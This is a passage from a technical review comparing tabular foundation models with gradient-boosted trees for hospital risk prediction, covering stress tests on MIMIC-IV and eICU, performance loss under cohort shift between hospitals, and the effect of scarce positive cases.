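The cohorts differ in too many ways to tell which property worsens foundation models' performance, so Pham and colleagues ran three stress tests on MIMIC-IV and eICU data. They varied one property in each test and measured AUPRC.

| What they varied | Range | Results without AWARE | Relative gain from AWARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 1,000 to 50,000 | Foundation models led at 1,000; above about 10,000, deep networks caught up with or overtook several of them | 0.3%, rising to 3–4% |
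| Columns | 10 to 500 | TabDPT was among the most sensitive to added columns; the best classical and deep models were fairly stable from 200 | 1–4%, rising to nearly 7% |
| Negatives per positive | 5 to 500 | All models declined; the best classical model fell sharply beyond 50, TabDPT and kNNPFN from 200 | 1.6%, rising to over 12% |

The advantage at 1,000 patients agrees with the generic benchmarks and is useful for a small hospital or an uncommon disease. The early plateau is probably related to the context size. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 patients gives the search more candidates, but the model still receives only 1,024 of them.

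The column test comes closest to isolating the problem with similarity. Pham and colleagues added columns in descending order of their contribution to a model's predictions, so most columns after the first few dozen added little but noise. As the table widened, unadapted TabDPT performed worse and the learned search helped more, as the lactate example would suggest.

Rarity is a weaker explanation for the trees' lead on eICU. The training set in this test always had 10,000 patients, so the number of positive cases fell from about 1,670 to 20 as the outcome was made rarer. The performance of the best classical model, from a group that includes the boosted trees, began to fall sharply at about 200 positives, whereas the foundation models TabDPT and kNNPFN held up until about 50. On this evidence, classical models are at least as vulnerable to imbalance as foundation models, although the paper's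 abstract emphasizes the decline of foundation models. Deep networks held up best under moderate imbalance.

The gains from AWARE are relative, so they may be modest in practice. A 12% gain would raise an AUPRC of 0.10 to 0.112.

### The HIPE infection task

The largest difference in the whole study appears where positive cases are scarcest. These are some of the results for predicting CPE in the Irish cohort:

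| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| kNNPFN with AWARE | 0.782 | 0.232 |
| TabTransformer (a deep network) | 0.781 | 0.080 |
| kNNPFN | 0.760 | 0.141 |
| XGBoost | 0.755 | 0.036 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.719 | 0.022 |
| TabNet | 0.558 | 0.111 |

The top two models are indistinguishable by AUROC. But kNNPFN with AWARE scores almost three times as high as TabTransformer on AUPRC, which depends much more on the few patients with the highest predicted risks. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.002.

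Comparing only AUROCs would miss this difference, but its exact size is uncertain. With 435 negatives for every positive, the 45,333 rows include only about 104 positive cases. If a fifth of the rows were in the test set, it would contain about 21 positive cases, and moving a handful of them to the top of the list could change the AUPRC a great deal. This may be why TabNet's AUPRC is three times that of XGBoost even though TabNet ranks patients little better than chance. The study gives a margin of ±0.020 for AWARE's 0.232, but this appears to come from repeated runs of the model and would not account for which patients happened to be in the test set. Most of the scores for models that don't use retrieval also come from the team's earlier paper on the same cohort.

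Each model was trained and tested within a single cohort. No model trained on MIMIC-IV was tested on eICU patients, and the eICU test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients. "Multi-cohort" here means that Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment in several cohorts. They call for testing at other sites, in later periods and prospectively, and for checks of calibration, which they did not measure.

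### Twelve tasks from registries and published studies

*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version, TabPFN 2.5, against 12 conventional methods on 12 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks come from eight public datasets with 788 to 139,528 patients each. They include predicting survival with colorectal cancer, predicting the spread of liver cancer and diagnosing cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. Event rates range from 2.5% to 72%.

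TabPFN had a higher AUROC than the best conventional method on two tasks and a lower one on ten. Most gaps were within 0.02. The best conventional method was a form of boosted trees on 11 tasks, and LightGBM on six of those. TabPFN's median runtime was 5.5 times that of the best conventional method, even though TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the others ran on ordinary processors.

TabPFN 2.5 could not accept the largest tables, so Shaktah and colleagues reduced every table with more than 100,000 rows to a random sample of 100,000. They describe a single protocol for all models, which suggests that the tree models were given the same reduced tables. The sampling therefore doesn't explain TabPFN's losses to the tree models. It may have hidden a slightly larger advantage for them, though, because a hospital using LightGBM would have no reason to discard up to 28% of its data.

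Other choices also put TabPFN at a disadvantage. The researchers compared it with whichever of the 12 methods had the highest test AUROC on each task, and the highest of 12 scores is partly due to luck. A hospital has to choose its method before it sees such results. They also replaced missing numbers with −9, which a decision tree can separate from real values with one split. TabPFN may treat −9 as a real measurement, even though its pretraining included tables with missing values.

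The count of two wins and ten losses is also weaker evidence than it seems. Five of the tasks use the same colorectal cancer registry. The confidence intervals leave out a major source of uncertainty because they come from resampling the training patients 100 times while keeping the test patients the same. In the smallest dataset, a 30% test set would have about 240 patients, and a different 240 could easily shift an AUROC by 0.02. It is fairer to describe the result as near-equality, as the paper's title does, but that is still clearly different from TabPFN's lead in its developers' own tests.

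### Foundation models lead in one database and XGBoost in another

Brima and Atemkeng compared two foundation models, TabPFN 2.6 and TabICL, with XGBoost, random forests, single decision trees and TabNet on two clinical databases. MIMIC-IV-ED contains about 425,000 emergency department visits from the hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-IV. On MIMIC-IV-ED, the models predicted the main diagnosis, its broader category, and whether the patient was admitted, discharged, transferred or died. On eICU, they predicted length of stay, severity of illness, discharge destination and resource use.

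The foundation models had the best average ranks on MIMIC-IV-ED, and XGBoost had the best on eICU. The paper puts the foundation models second on eICU in its results, but puts random forests and decision trees second in its discussion. Brima and Atemkeng repeated each task many times, changing the minimum number of patients a class needed to stay in the data. The averages therefore cover 45 comparisons on MIMIC-IV-ED and 32 on eICU but only three and four outcomes, respectively, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

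The researchers' main measure was macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its positive predictive value and its sensitivity. To calculate it, they assigned each patient to the class with the highest predicted probability, which with two classes means a cut-off of 50%.

A 50% cut-off can hide a good ranking. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients die. A model gives its 50 highest-risk patients a 40% risk each, and 20 of them die, which matches the predicted risk. No patient reaches 50%, so the model predicts no deaths. Its F1 for deaths is 0 and its macro F1 is 0.49. A second model ranks the patients in the same order but gives the top 50 a risk of 60%. Its F1 for deaths is 0.40 and its macro F1 is 0.68, even though its ranking is no better and its risks are too high.

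This matters because Brima and Atemkeng tuned the trees and TabNet to maximise F1 and also ran them with class weights, which tend to raise the predicted risk of rare classes. The foundation models had neither advantage. This makes the lead of TabPFN and TabICL on MIMIC-IV-ED more convincing than it looks, and their loss on eICU less convincing. The use of F1 probably does not fully explain the reversal, since it applied to both databases and unweighted trees often did as well as weighted ones. But the study does not report AUROC or AUPRC, so we cannot tell whether XGBoost ranked the eICU patients better by risk or only classified more of them correctly at the cut-off.

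Brima and Atemkeng recommend XGBoost for data from several hospitals. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of using several hospitals, because the outcomes changed along with the database. One outcome, severity, is a score the researchers calculated from signs such as ventilation, dialysis and level of consciousness. Some of this information appears to be among the inputs, and tree-based models like XGBoost are well suited to learning this kind of scoring rule.

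The AWARE results give the recommendation some support. On infection tasks, an unadapted foundation model again kept up with boosted trees on data from the Boston hospital but fell behind on eICU by both AUROC and AUPRC. But those eICU tables also had three to five times as many patients and rarer outcomes, so the mixture of hospitals is only one possible cause. *Beyond IID* found a similar weakness on generic tables with more than 100,000 training rows, so size alone might explain the gap.

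### Clinical studies in which TabPFN wins

Other clinical comparisons don't show an overall advantage for tree-based models. Shaktah and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier studies, 12 of them from one research group. TabPFN did better in seven, other methods did better in seven, and the result depended on the task in the remaining seven. The studies prepared and tuned their models differently, so these counts can't establish which method is better, but they rule out any simple claim that foundation models fail on clinical data.

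*Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearer wins for TabPFN. The task was to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using data from the 24 hours before admission. The study included 44,324 patients at a hospital in Qingdao, China, of whom 11.7% developed the condition. On held-out patients from the same hospital, TabPFN had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.935 for LightGBM and 0.916 for XGBoost. TabPFN used a context of 10,000 patients, whereas the other models apparently learned from all 35,000 or so in the training set.

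The article describes no tuning of the competing models, which may explain part of the gap, as XGBoost loses about 150 Elo points on TabArena when run with default settings. Xu and colleagues also report an even larger lead for TabPFN in AUPRC, 0.931 against 0.831, but this is hard to reconcile with its reported positive predictive value of 0.807 at a sensitivity of 0.542. A model with those values could reach an AUPRC of about 0.93 only if its ranking were otherwise almost perfect, and its AUROC would then be close to 0.99. The AUROC comparison is therefore safer evidence. TabPFN's AUROC was 0.859 on MIMIC-IV patients in Boston, but the article gives no corresponding result for LightGBM, so it is unclear which model would have been the better choice there.

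Most of this clinical evidence concerns older versions of TabPFN. TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 could process most hospital cohorts whole, without discarding patients or searching for similar ones. This could remove one likely cause of the poor results on eICU, but it would not necessarily help with tables that have hundreds of weakly predictive columns.

The favourable ranking from Cannistraci and Vogt covers TabPFN-3 and TabFM, but only eight of its 171 tables are clinical, so it mostly reflects generic data. Six of the eight have fewer than 10,000 rows, a size at which foundation models are expected to do well. The other two come from eICU and MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston database, and have 74 columns each. Cannistraci and Vogt also limited the context to 3,000 rows, or 1,500 for TabDPT, so they did not test the main advantage of the newer models.

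Their experiment on network depth compares clinical and generic tables more directly. When they kept only one of TabPFN-3's 24 layers and replaced the rest with a linear map, its AUROC fell by 0.009 on MIMIC-III and by an average of 0.006 across all 171 tables. Intensive care data therefore seem to need only slightly more of the network's depth than generic tables do. This makes it less likely that the foundation models struggle with such data because their networks are too small, and is consistent with Pham and colleagues' view that the choice of context matters more.

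## What changes between hospitals and how much performance is lost

Almost all the comparisons so far tested models on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A hospital that buys a model, however, is usually getting one developed without its own patients or record system. Cohort shift is any difference between the patients and data used to develop a model and those it is later used on. Some shifts make a model worse at ranking patients, and others make its predicted risks less accurate. A hospital can detect only some of these shifts before it knows the outcomes.

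### Patient mix, event rate and the link between features and outcome

Let x be everything in a patient's row except the outcome, and y the outcome. The joint distribution p(x, y) is how often each combination of row and outcome occurs. It splits into two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here x is a patient's features and y is the outcome. The patient mix is p(x), the event rate is p(y), the risk for a patient with given features is p(y | x), and the distribution of features among patients with or without the outcome is p(x | y). Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) use these terms to define three kinds of shift in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. A covariate shift changes p(x), a label shift changes p(y), and a concept shift changes p(y | x). They say that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three.

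The invented example below has one input column, lactate, which is either high or normal. A model trained at hospital A has learned the true risks there, 30% for high lactate and 5% for normal. Each of the other hospitals differs from A in one respect.

| Hospital | Patients with high lactate | True risk if high | True risk if normal | Event rate | AUROC of A's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 0.72 |
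| Sicker patients | 90% | 30% | 5% | 27.5% | 0.56 |
| Rarer outcome | 16% | 7% | 1% | 2% | 0.72 |
| Better treatment | 20% | 10% | 5% | 6% | 0.57 |

Each AUROC is calculated from the shares of patients with and without the outcome who have high lactate. At hospital A, these shares are 60% and 15.6%, so the AUROC is (1 + 0.600 − 0.156) / 2 = 0.72.

The hospital with sicker patients has a different p(x) but the same p(y | x), so every predicted risk is still correct. AUROC still falls to 0.56, because nine in ten patients there have the same risk and the model cannot rank them against each other. No other model that uses only this column could do better. A fall in AUROC at a new hospital therefore does not prove that the model learned something false.

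Where the outcome is rarer, patients with and without it have the same feature distributions as at hospital A, so AUROC stays the same. The predicted risks are four to five times too high, but developers can correct them if they know the new event rate. Better treatment of patients with a high lactate changes p(y | x), which worsens both calibration and AUROC. The model still predicts a 30% risk for these patients when only 10% have the outcome, and lactate no longer separates patients with and without the outcome as well.

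According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), which of these patterns to expect depends partly on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. In many prognosis tasks, such as predicting death, the features help to cause the outcome. Admitting different patients then changes p(x) but not p(y | x), so predicted risks stay correct, although how well the model ranks patients may change. In many diagnosis tasks the disease causes the features, as a malignant tumour does for ADNEX. If the disease becomes more or less common, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not, so the model ranks patients as well as before, but its predicted risks become inaccurate. Sepsis prediction probably falls between the two, because the infection may already be causing some of the abnormal results.

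Predicted risks stay accurate when the patient mix changes if the model learned the true risk for every kind of patient, but it may not have done so for patients who were rare in training. For example, if the highest lactate in the training data was 10, boosted trees would treat a lactate of 15 as if it were 10, while logistic regression would extend the upward trend it had fitted, and either prediction could be wrong.

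Without outcomes, a hospital can still compare its columns with those in the training data. A rise in the share of high lactates from 20% to 90% would be obvious. The rarer outcome reduces that share only from 20% to 16%, and the hospital cannot tell from the column whether the patient mix or the event rate caused the drop. Better treatment doesn't change the column, so a hospital can detect it only from outcomes. Knowing the event rate would not identify the cause either, because it differs from hospital A's in all three of the other hospitals.

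### Differences in recording, treatment and definitions

Hospitals also differ in how they produce data. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger et al., 2025) combines nine intensive care databases from three continents, with about 400,000 patients. According to the paper, the likely sources of shift are differences in devices and record systems, hospital policies on drugs and blood tests, rules for including patients, and the variables available. One database comes from a children's hospital, and another includes only patients with a suspected infection.

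Even two American databases can differ a great deal in what staff measure. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) compared the first 48 hours of intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV and eICU. Lactate was available for 68% of MIMIC-IV stays and 36% of eICU stays, troponin (a marker of heart damage) for 24% and 5%, and the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside score of consciousness) for 99% and 65%. Units also varied within eICU, where some hospitals reported C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in mg/dL and others in mg/L. The researchers had to correct this tenfold difference result by result.

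*TWICE* (2026), which describes a model that forecasts the course of an intensive care stay, illustrates the total effect. Summaries of 24 hours of data contained an average of 154 recorded values per prediction at the hospital group where the researchers developed the model, compared with 84 in MIMIC-IV and 55 in eICU.

Treatment policy can change the link between features and outcome. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their effect on blood pressure should be similar everywhere. But patients who receive them die more often, because doctors give them to the sickest patients. That association would weaken in a hospital that gives the drugs more freely.

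Definitions that depend on treatment can have a similar effect. *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation* (Liao and Voldman, 2023) defines acute respiratory failure by the start of a certain kind of mechanical ventilation, and shock by the use of a vasopressor. A hospital that ventilates patients earlier will therefore record more respiratory failure in the same patients. Diagnosis codes cause the same problem, as when Toronto and Stanford coded high potassium differently.

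The table sets out the likely consequences of each change when it occurs alone.

| What changes | Ranking | Predicted risks | Can a hospital see it without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Often changes, even for a perfect model | Stay correct where the model learned the true risks | Yes |
| Event rate, with p(x \| y) the same | Stays the same | Become wrong | Partly, but it can look like a change in patient mix |
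| Treatment | Can get worse | Become wrong | Only if the treatments are among the columns |
| Devices or units | Can get worse | Become wrong | Usually |
| Which tests staff order | Gets worse if the model relies on it | Become wrong if the model relies on it | Yes |
| Outcome definition | Can get worse | Become wrong | Only by comparing the definitions |

### When the model relies on which tests staff order

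A change in testing can disable a model even if the patients are identical. Suppose that staff at hospital A measure lactate only when they are worried, which is in 20% of patients. Of these patients, 15% have the event, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall event rate is:

0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 1% = 3.8%

Hospital B measures lactate in every patient on arrival. A model that relies only on whether lactate was measured gives all of them a risk of 15%. If B's patients are like A's, the true rate is 3.8%, so the model predicts 150 events per 1,000 patients when 38 occur. Its AUROC falls from 0.81 at hospital A to 0.50 at hospital B because every patient has the same score. At a hospital that never measures lactate, the same model would give every patient a risk of 1%, about a quarter of the true rate.

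At hospital A, a lactate result meant that someone was worried about the patient. At hospital B it doesn't, so p(y | x) has changed even though the patients and their outcomes have not. This failure is easy to spot in advance because the share of patients with a lactate result rises from 20% to 100%.

Real models also use the lactate value itself and many other columns, so they should lose less performance. Pike (2026) measured this loss in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, and tested them on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and 43,878 patients at 204 eICU hospitals. Each row of the table adds inputs to those in the row above.

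| Inputs | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Trends, severity and variability over 48 hours | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| How often and when staff took measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends helped in both Boston and the eICU hospitals, but the timing and frequency of measurements helped only in Boston. When Pike gave every eICU hospital equal weight, this information made predictions slightly worse on average and improved them in only 48% of the hospitals. The harm was far smaller than in the lactate example. Most of the difference between Boston and eICU is present without the timing inputs, so they cannot be its main cause.

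In the reverse experiment, Pike trained the models on eICU, and timing and frequency improved predictions both in eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston. The improvement remained when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients. A model trained on data from many hospitals may learn which testing habits are informative in general, but other differences between the two databases could also explain the result.

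Pike then randomly removed three quarters of the measurements from the eICU test records. Models trained on complete records did worse with the timing inputs than without them. Retraining on equally sparse records restored the benefit but made predictions on complete records worse. The problem was therefore the mismatch between training and test records, not simply the lack of data.

### Losses between four databases in 2023

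In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) had earlier shown how large the total loss can be. They applied the same preprocessing to 334,812 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID (Swiss) and AUMCdb (Dutch), then trained a separate model on each database and tested it on the others. The outcomes were death in intensive care, acute kidney injury within six hours and sepsis within six hours. The models were deep networks that took time series as input, not single rows of a table, so the exact losses may not apply to tabular models.

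When models were trained and tested on the same database, AUROC was 0.842–0.861 for death, 0.826–0.885 for kidney injury and 0.741–0.816 for sepsis. The largest loss was 0.210, when the kidney injury model trained on the Dutch database was tested on eICU patients. Most Dutch admissions (72%) were surgical, whereas most eICU admissions (79%) were medical, and kidney injury was about half as common in Dutch stays (18.6% versus 37.9%). Models trained on MIMIC-IV or eICU tended to transfer better, especially between those two databases.

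Training on three databases together and testing on the fourth reduced the loss in performance. These pooled models often ranked patients about as well as the best model trained on a single database, which is useful because a hospital cannot know in advance which single database will suit it best. But the pooled models frequently overestimated risk, so ranking patients well was not enough to make them ready to use.

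The researchers also tried five training methods designed to help models work at new hospitals, but none consistently beat ordinary pooled training. VREx, for example, raised AUROC for kidney injury in the Swiss database from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656.

A stable AUROC can be misleading when a model is moved between hospitals. In this study, a sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 on MIMIC-IV. The MIMIC-IV patients were evidently easier to rank by risk, and the transferred model fell 0.055 short of the local one. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a local model for comparison whenever there is enough data.

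In the same year, Liao and Voldman trained models, including logistic regression, random forests and deep networks, on each of MIMIC-IV and eICU and tested them on the other. For death in hospital, AUROC fell by between 0.015 and 0.066. For acute respiratory failure, the AUROC of a random forest trained on eICU fell by 0.322 when it was tested on MIMIC-IV. Liao and Voldman suspect that the definition of respiratory failure caused this drop, because it depends on when a hospital uses ventilation and how completely it records this.

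That loss of 0.322 also started from an eICU score of about 0.99, which is implausibly high for a real prediction. Some inputs may have partly revealed the outcome in eICU, and if so, much of the drop was not a loss of real predictive ability. Models trained on MIMIC-IV to predict respiratory failure mostly scored higher on eICU than on MIMIC-IV, which also suggests that the eICU version of the task was unusually easy.

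### Newer tests in more hospitals

Uddin and colleagues tested gradient-boosted trees more directly. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data on intensive care patients admitted to the Boston hospital between about 2008 and 2016. They then tested the models, without retraining, on later patients in Boston and on 54,696 stays at 205 eICU hospitals. They also tested logistic regression and two versions of their own deep network, which represents each stay as a graph of measurements. The figures are AUROCs.

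| Model | Boston, same period | Boston, 2017–2019 | Boston, 2020–2022 | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Graph network, revised | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Graph network, original | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Performance did not visibly decline over time in Boston, even though the last period overlaps the COVID-19 pandemic. At other hospitals, the trees' performance fell by about 0.07, but they were still useful. On the stays with a prediction from APACHE IVa, an established intensive care score, the trees reached 0.825 and APACHE 0.788, although the trees used 48 hours of data and APACHE only 24.

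Logistic regression did almost as well as the trees in Boston but fell 0.09 behind them in eICU. Validation within one hospital would have made the two look nearly interchangeable. Missing data may be part of the explanation. The logistic regression had a separate input to indicate that a variable was missing. Only about 1% of Boston stays lacked a Glasgow Coma Scale score, and those were presumably unusual cases, so the coefficient for that input was estimated from few examples and then applied to 35% of eICU stays. Pike's logistic regression also got worse in eICU as the inputs became more complex, while the tree-based models improved when given trends.

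The tree models also had a lower AUROC in eICU stays without a Glasgow Coma Scale score (0.768) than in stays with one (0.856). The patients in these groups may differ in other ways, but a hospital that seldom records the score should expect a below-average AUROC.

Performance also varied among the eICU hospitals. In the 115 with enough patients and deaths for an estimate, the median AUROC of the trees was 0.817, and half of the hospitals fell between 0.772 and 0.853. Some of this spread is chance, because many of these hospitals had few deaths. *COMBIO* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.703 across 112 eICU hospitals for a simpler mortality score based on routine blood tests, with half of the hospitals between 0.674 and 0.725. It estimates that about 55% of this variation reflected real differences between hospitals.

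*TWICE* compares its event-sequence model with the strongest conventional model in two outside databases. With a few tasks left out, the average difference between them was about zero in MIMIC-IV but 0.026 in favour of the event-sequence model in eICU.

Londschien and colleagues tried to reduce the losses of boosted trees in new databases. Their method, anchor boosting, penalises a model whose predictions are systematically too high or too low in any one of the training databases. For a numeric outcome it minimises:

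loss = Σ over databases e [ Σ over patients i in e (error_i)² + (γ − 1) × n_e × (mean error in e)² ]

Here n_e is the number of observations in database e, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary boosting. If a database has 1,000 observations and the predictions for them are too low by 0.1 on average, γ = 4 adds 3 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 30 to the loss.

With a well-chosen γ, the method reduced the squared error in predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, by around 1% in four new databases and 3% in the children's hospital. These gains are small, but in some databases a model trained only on local patients needed about twice as many of them to match the improved model. Choosing γ is difficult because the usual approach of leaving out one training database at a time gives values that are too small for the most unusual hospitals.

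The same study measures how far a hospital is from the training data by the number of local patients needed to train a model that matches the transferred one. For creatinine at the children's hospital, fewer than 100 were needed. The researchers recommend using an outside model unchanged when local data are very scarce, and refitting it to local patients when somewhat more data are available. With plenty of local data, a model trained on local patients alone does best.

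### Whether the best model at home is also the best elsewhere

A hospital choosing a model needs to know how much performance each model loses when the data shift and whether the models' ranking holds. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Gardner and colleagues' TableShift, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a test set from a different group than the training data. TableShift compares the accuracy of 19 tuned methods, including XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, on the original and new groups.

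Accuracy on the original group and accuracy on the new groups had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. No method consistently beat the boosted trees on the new groups. Methods designed to resist shifts had smaller gaps between the two accuracies, but mainly because they were less accurate on the original group.

Several TableShift tasks concern health, but none tests a move to a new hospital. These are the four closest to hospital prediction, with the change in accuracy for the best-tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model:

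| Task | Groups that differ between training and test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.1 |
| Readmission with diabetes | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | −3.4 |

These losses are not typical of all shifts, because Gardner and colleagues only included tasks on which well-tuned models lost a significant amount.

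The correlation of 0.81 is also weaker support for choosing a model than it appears, because it pools 15 tasks of very different difficulty. Even if the order of the methods within each task were random, easy tasks would tend to have high accuracy in both groups and hard tasks low accuracy in both. Accuracy also depends on the event rate. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is 95% accurate when the event rate is 5% and 85% accurate when it is 15%. The study found a correlation of about 0.7 between a changed event rate and a loss of accuracy, and some of that could come from this arithmetic alone.

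*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to nine foundation models, including TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and TabFM. It used AUROC, which avoids the problem with accuracy, but only three of the TableShift datasets, none of which has a hospital outcome. HELOC is used to predict whether people repay a home loan, and Voting to predict turnout in the American South from data on other regions. Childhood Lead, which comes from a national health survey, is used to predict high levels of lead in children's blood across levels of household poverty.

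The models lost between 0.003 and 0.060 in AUROC. These losses are small compared with the worst hospital results, but the data include no shift comparable to a change in which tests staff order. The study also left out gradient-boosted trees, so it cannot show whether foundation models lose more or less performance than those trees when data shift.

The paper is inconsistent about which shift matters most. It reports the largest losses for Childhood Lead, where household poverty differs, and smaller ones for HELOC, its example of a changed event rate. Yet it concludes that a changed event rate is the most important shift, and says this agrees with TableShift. The experiment could not show which shift matters most, because it used only one dataset for each kind of shift and the datasets differ in many other ways.

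Its comparison of pretraining data is also unreliable because it classes TabPFN version 2 as pretrained on real tables, although Hollmann and colleagues trained that version only on synthetic ones.

Loza and colleagues also report that models with a higher AUROC on the original group tend to have a higher AUROC on the new group. Together with TableShift, this is the best argument that gains on ordinary benchmarks carry over. Similarly, the four models tested by Uddin and colleagues ranked in the same order in Boston and in eICU. A model that performs clearly worse on its original data is probably a poor choice elsewhere too.

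The argument is much weaker for models with similar scores. On HELOC, all nine foundation models scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on the original group. TabICL and TabICLv2 had middling scores there but did best on the new group. The original test set had only 278 rows, too few to rank models this close together. *Beyond IID* likewise found that random splits of its grouped tables gave misleading model rankings.

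The finding also concerns models tested on the same task before and after a shift. A hospital that relies on a generic leaderboard assumes that the leaderboard predicts performance on clinical tables, and that performance on one hospital's tables predicts performance at another. The eICU results from Pham and colleagues show that the first assumption can fail.

### Foundation models on patients from elsewhere

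Few studies have moved a tabular foundation model from one group of patients to another and also reported how a competing model performed. One favourable case comes from survival models, which predict how long patients will live using data in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. *SurvFM enables tabular foundation models for right-censored survival prediction* (2026) used two groups of patients with myelodysplastic syndromes, a family of blood cancers, one with 2,384 patients and the other with 116. The researchers trained models on each group and tested them on the other without refitting.

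The adapted foundation models remained competitive in a comparison of 17 models. When trained on the larger group, a version based on TabDPT had the lowest error in predicting average survival time over three years. However, the test set had only 116 patients, 86 of whom died, so the leading models could easily rank differently in another sample.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation* (Pham, Cotugno and colleagues, 2026) adapted three foundation models to predict survival in intensive care patients. The best C-index, the chance that a model ranks two patients correctly by survival time, was 0.856 on MIMIC-IV and 0.797 on eICU, ahead of every conventional model. These scores come from models trained and tested within the same database, so they are not evidence of transfer, although the paper's discussion mentions improvements "under cross-cohort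 evaluation". The difference between the two scores does not measure transfer loss either, because the models, patients and outcomes all differ. The MIMIC-IV models predicted death in hospital, and the eICU models predicted death in intensive care.

The clearest comparison with boosted trees comes from a small diagnostic study in Wuhan, China. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 54 routine blood results to identify a form of asthma whose main symptom is a cough. The researchers trained TabPFN and XGBoost on 428 patients and tested both on three other groups. The figures are AUROCs, with 95% intervals for the group from the other hospital.

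| Test patients | Number | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same period | 105 | 0.964 | 0.890 |
| Same hospital, 2025 | 59 | 0.925 | 0.846 |
| Another hospital, 2025 | 78 | 0.858 (0.763–0.943) | 0.912 (0.842–0.982) |

TabPFN lost 0.106 between the first group and the last, slightly more than the 0.094 it lost between Qingdao and Boston in the kidney injury study by Xu and colleagues. An AUROC of 0.858 may still be useful for screening. But TabPFN went from leading by 0.074 in the first test, at the home hospital, to trailing by 0.054 at the other hospital.

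The intervals overlap widely, so the reversal could be due to chance. The handling of missing test results might also have contributed. The researchers filled the gaps with values from similar patients for XGBoost but left them blank for TabPFN, so only TabPFN could learn from which tests were missing. That pattern may differ between hospitals, even within the same city.

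## How models learn from few positive cases

A model can also do badly at the hospital that supplied its training data if few patients there had the outcome. At an event rate of 0.5%, a cohort of 10,000 admissions contains only 50 events, so the model has 50 examples from which to learn how patients with the outcome differ from the rest.

### Why events matter more than rows

Suppose that 30 of the 50 patients who died had a high lactate, compared with 2,000 of the 9,950 who survived. The odds of a high lactate are 30 to 20 among the deaths and 2,000 to 7,950 among the survivors, which gives an odds ratio of 6.0. The uncertainty in the logarithm of this ratio depends on all four counts:

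standard error = √(1/30 + 1/20 + 1/2,000 + 1/7,950) = 0.29

The two counts of deaths contribute more than 99% of the sum under the root. Ten times as many deaths would therefore change the result a lot, while increasing the survivors by the same factor would barely affect it.

| Deaths | Survivors | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9,950 | 3.4–10.5 |
| 50 | 99,500 | 3.4–10.5 |
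| 500 | 9,950 | 5.0–7.2 |

Hospital tables also have many columns, and with few events some useless columns will look informative by chance. Suppose a table has 500 yes-or-no columns that are unrelated to death and true for half of all patients. If 50 patients died, about three of these columns will be true for at least 70% or at most 30% of those who died. If 500 patients died, practically none of the columns will be that far from half.

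Scarcity is different from imbalance. A cohort with 50 events among 100 patients is balanced but has few events, whereas one with 5,000 events among a million patients is very imbalanced but has plenty. Experiments often confound the two. When Pham and colleagues made outcomes rarer in a training set of fixed size, the number of events also fell, so their test cannot show whether scarcity or imbalance did the harm.

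McDowell and colleagues separated the effect of class imbalance from the effect of having few positive cases in an experiment with TabPFN-2.5. They kept 50 rows of the rarer class in the context and varied the number of rows from the other class. In the example they show, on a chess dataset, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) stayed about the same once the other class had at least 50 rows, even as further rows made the data more imbalanced. However, accuracy on the worse-predicted class fell because they did not adjust the cut-off as the imbalance grew.

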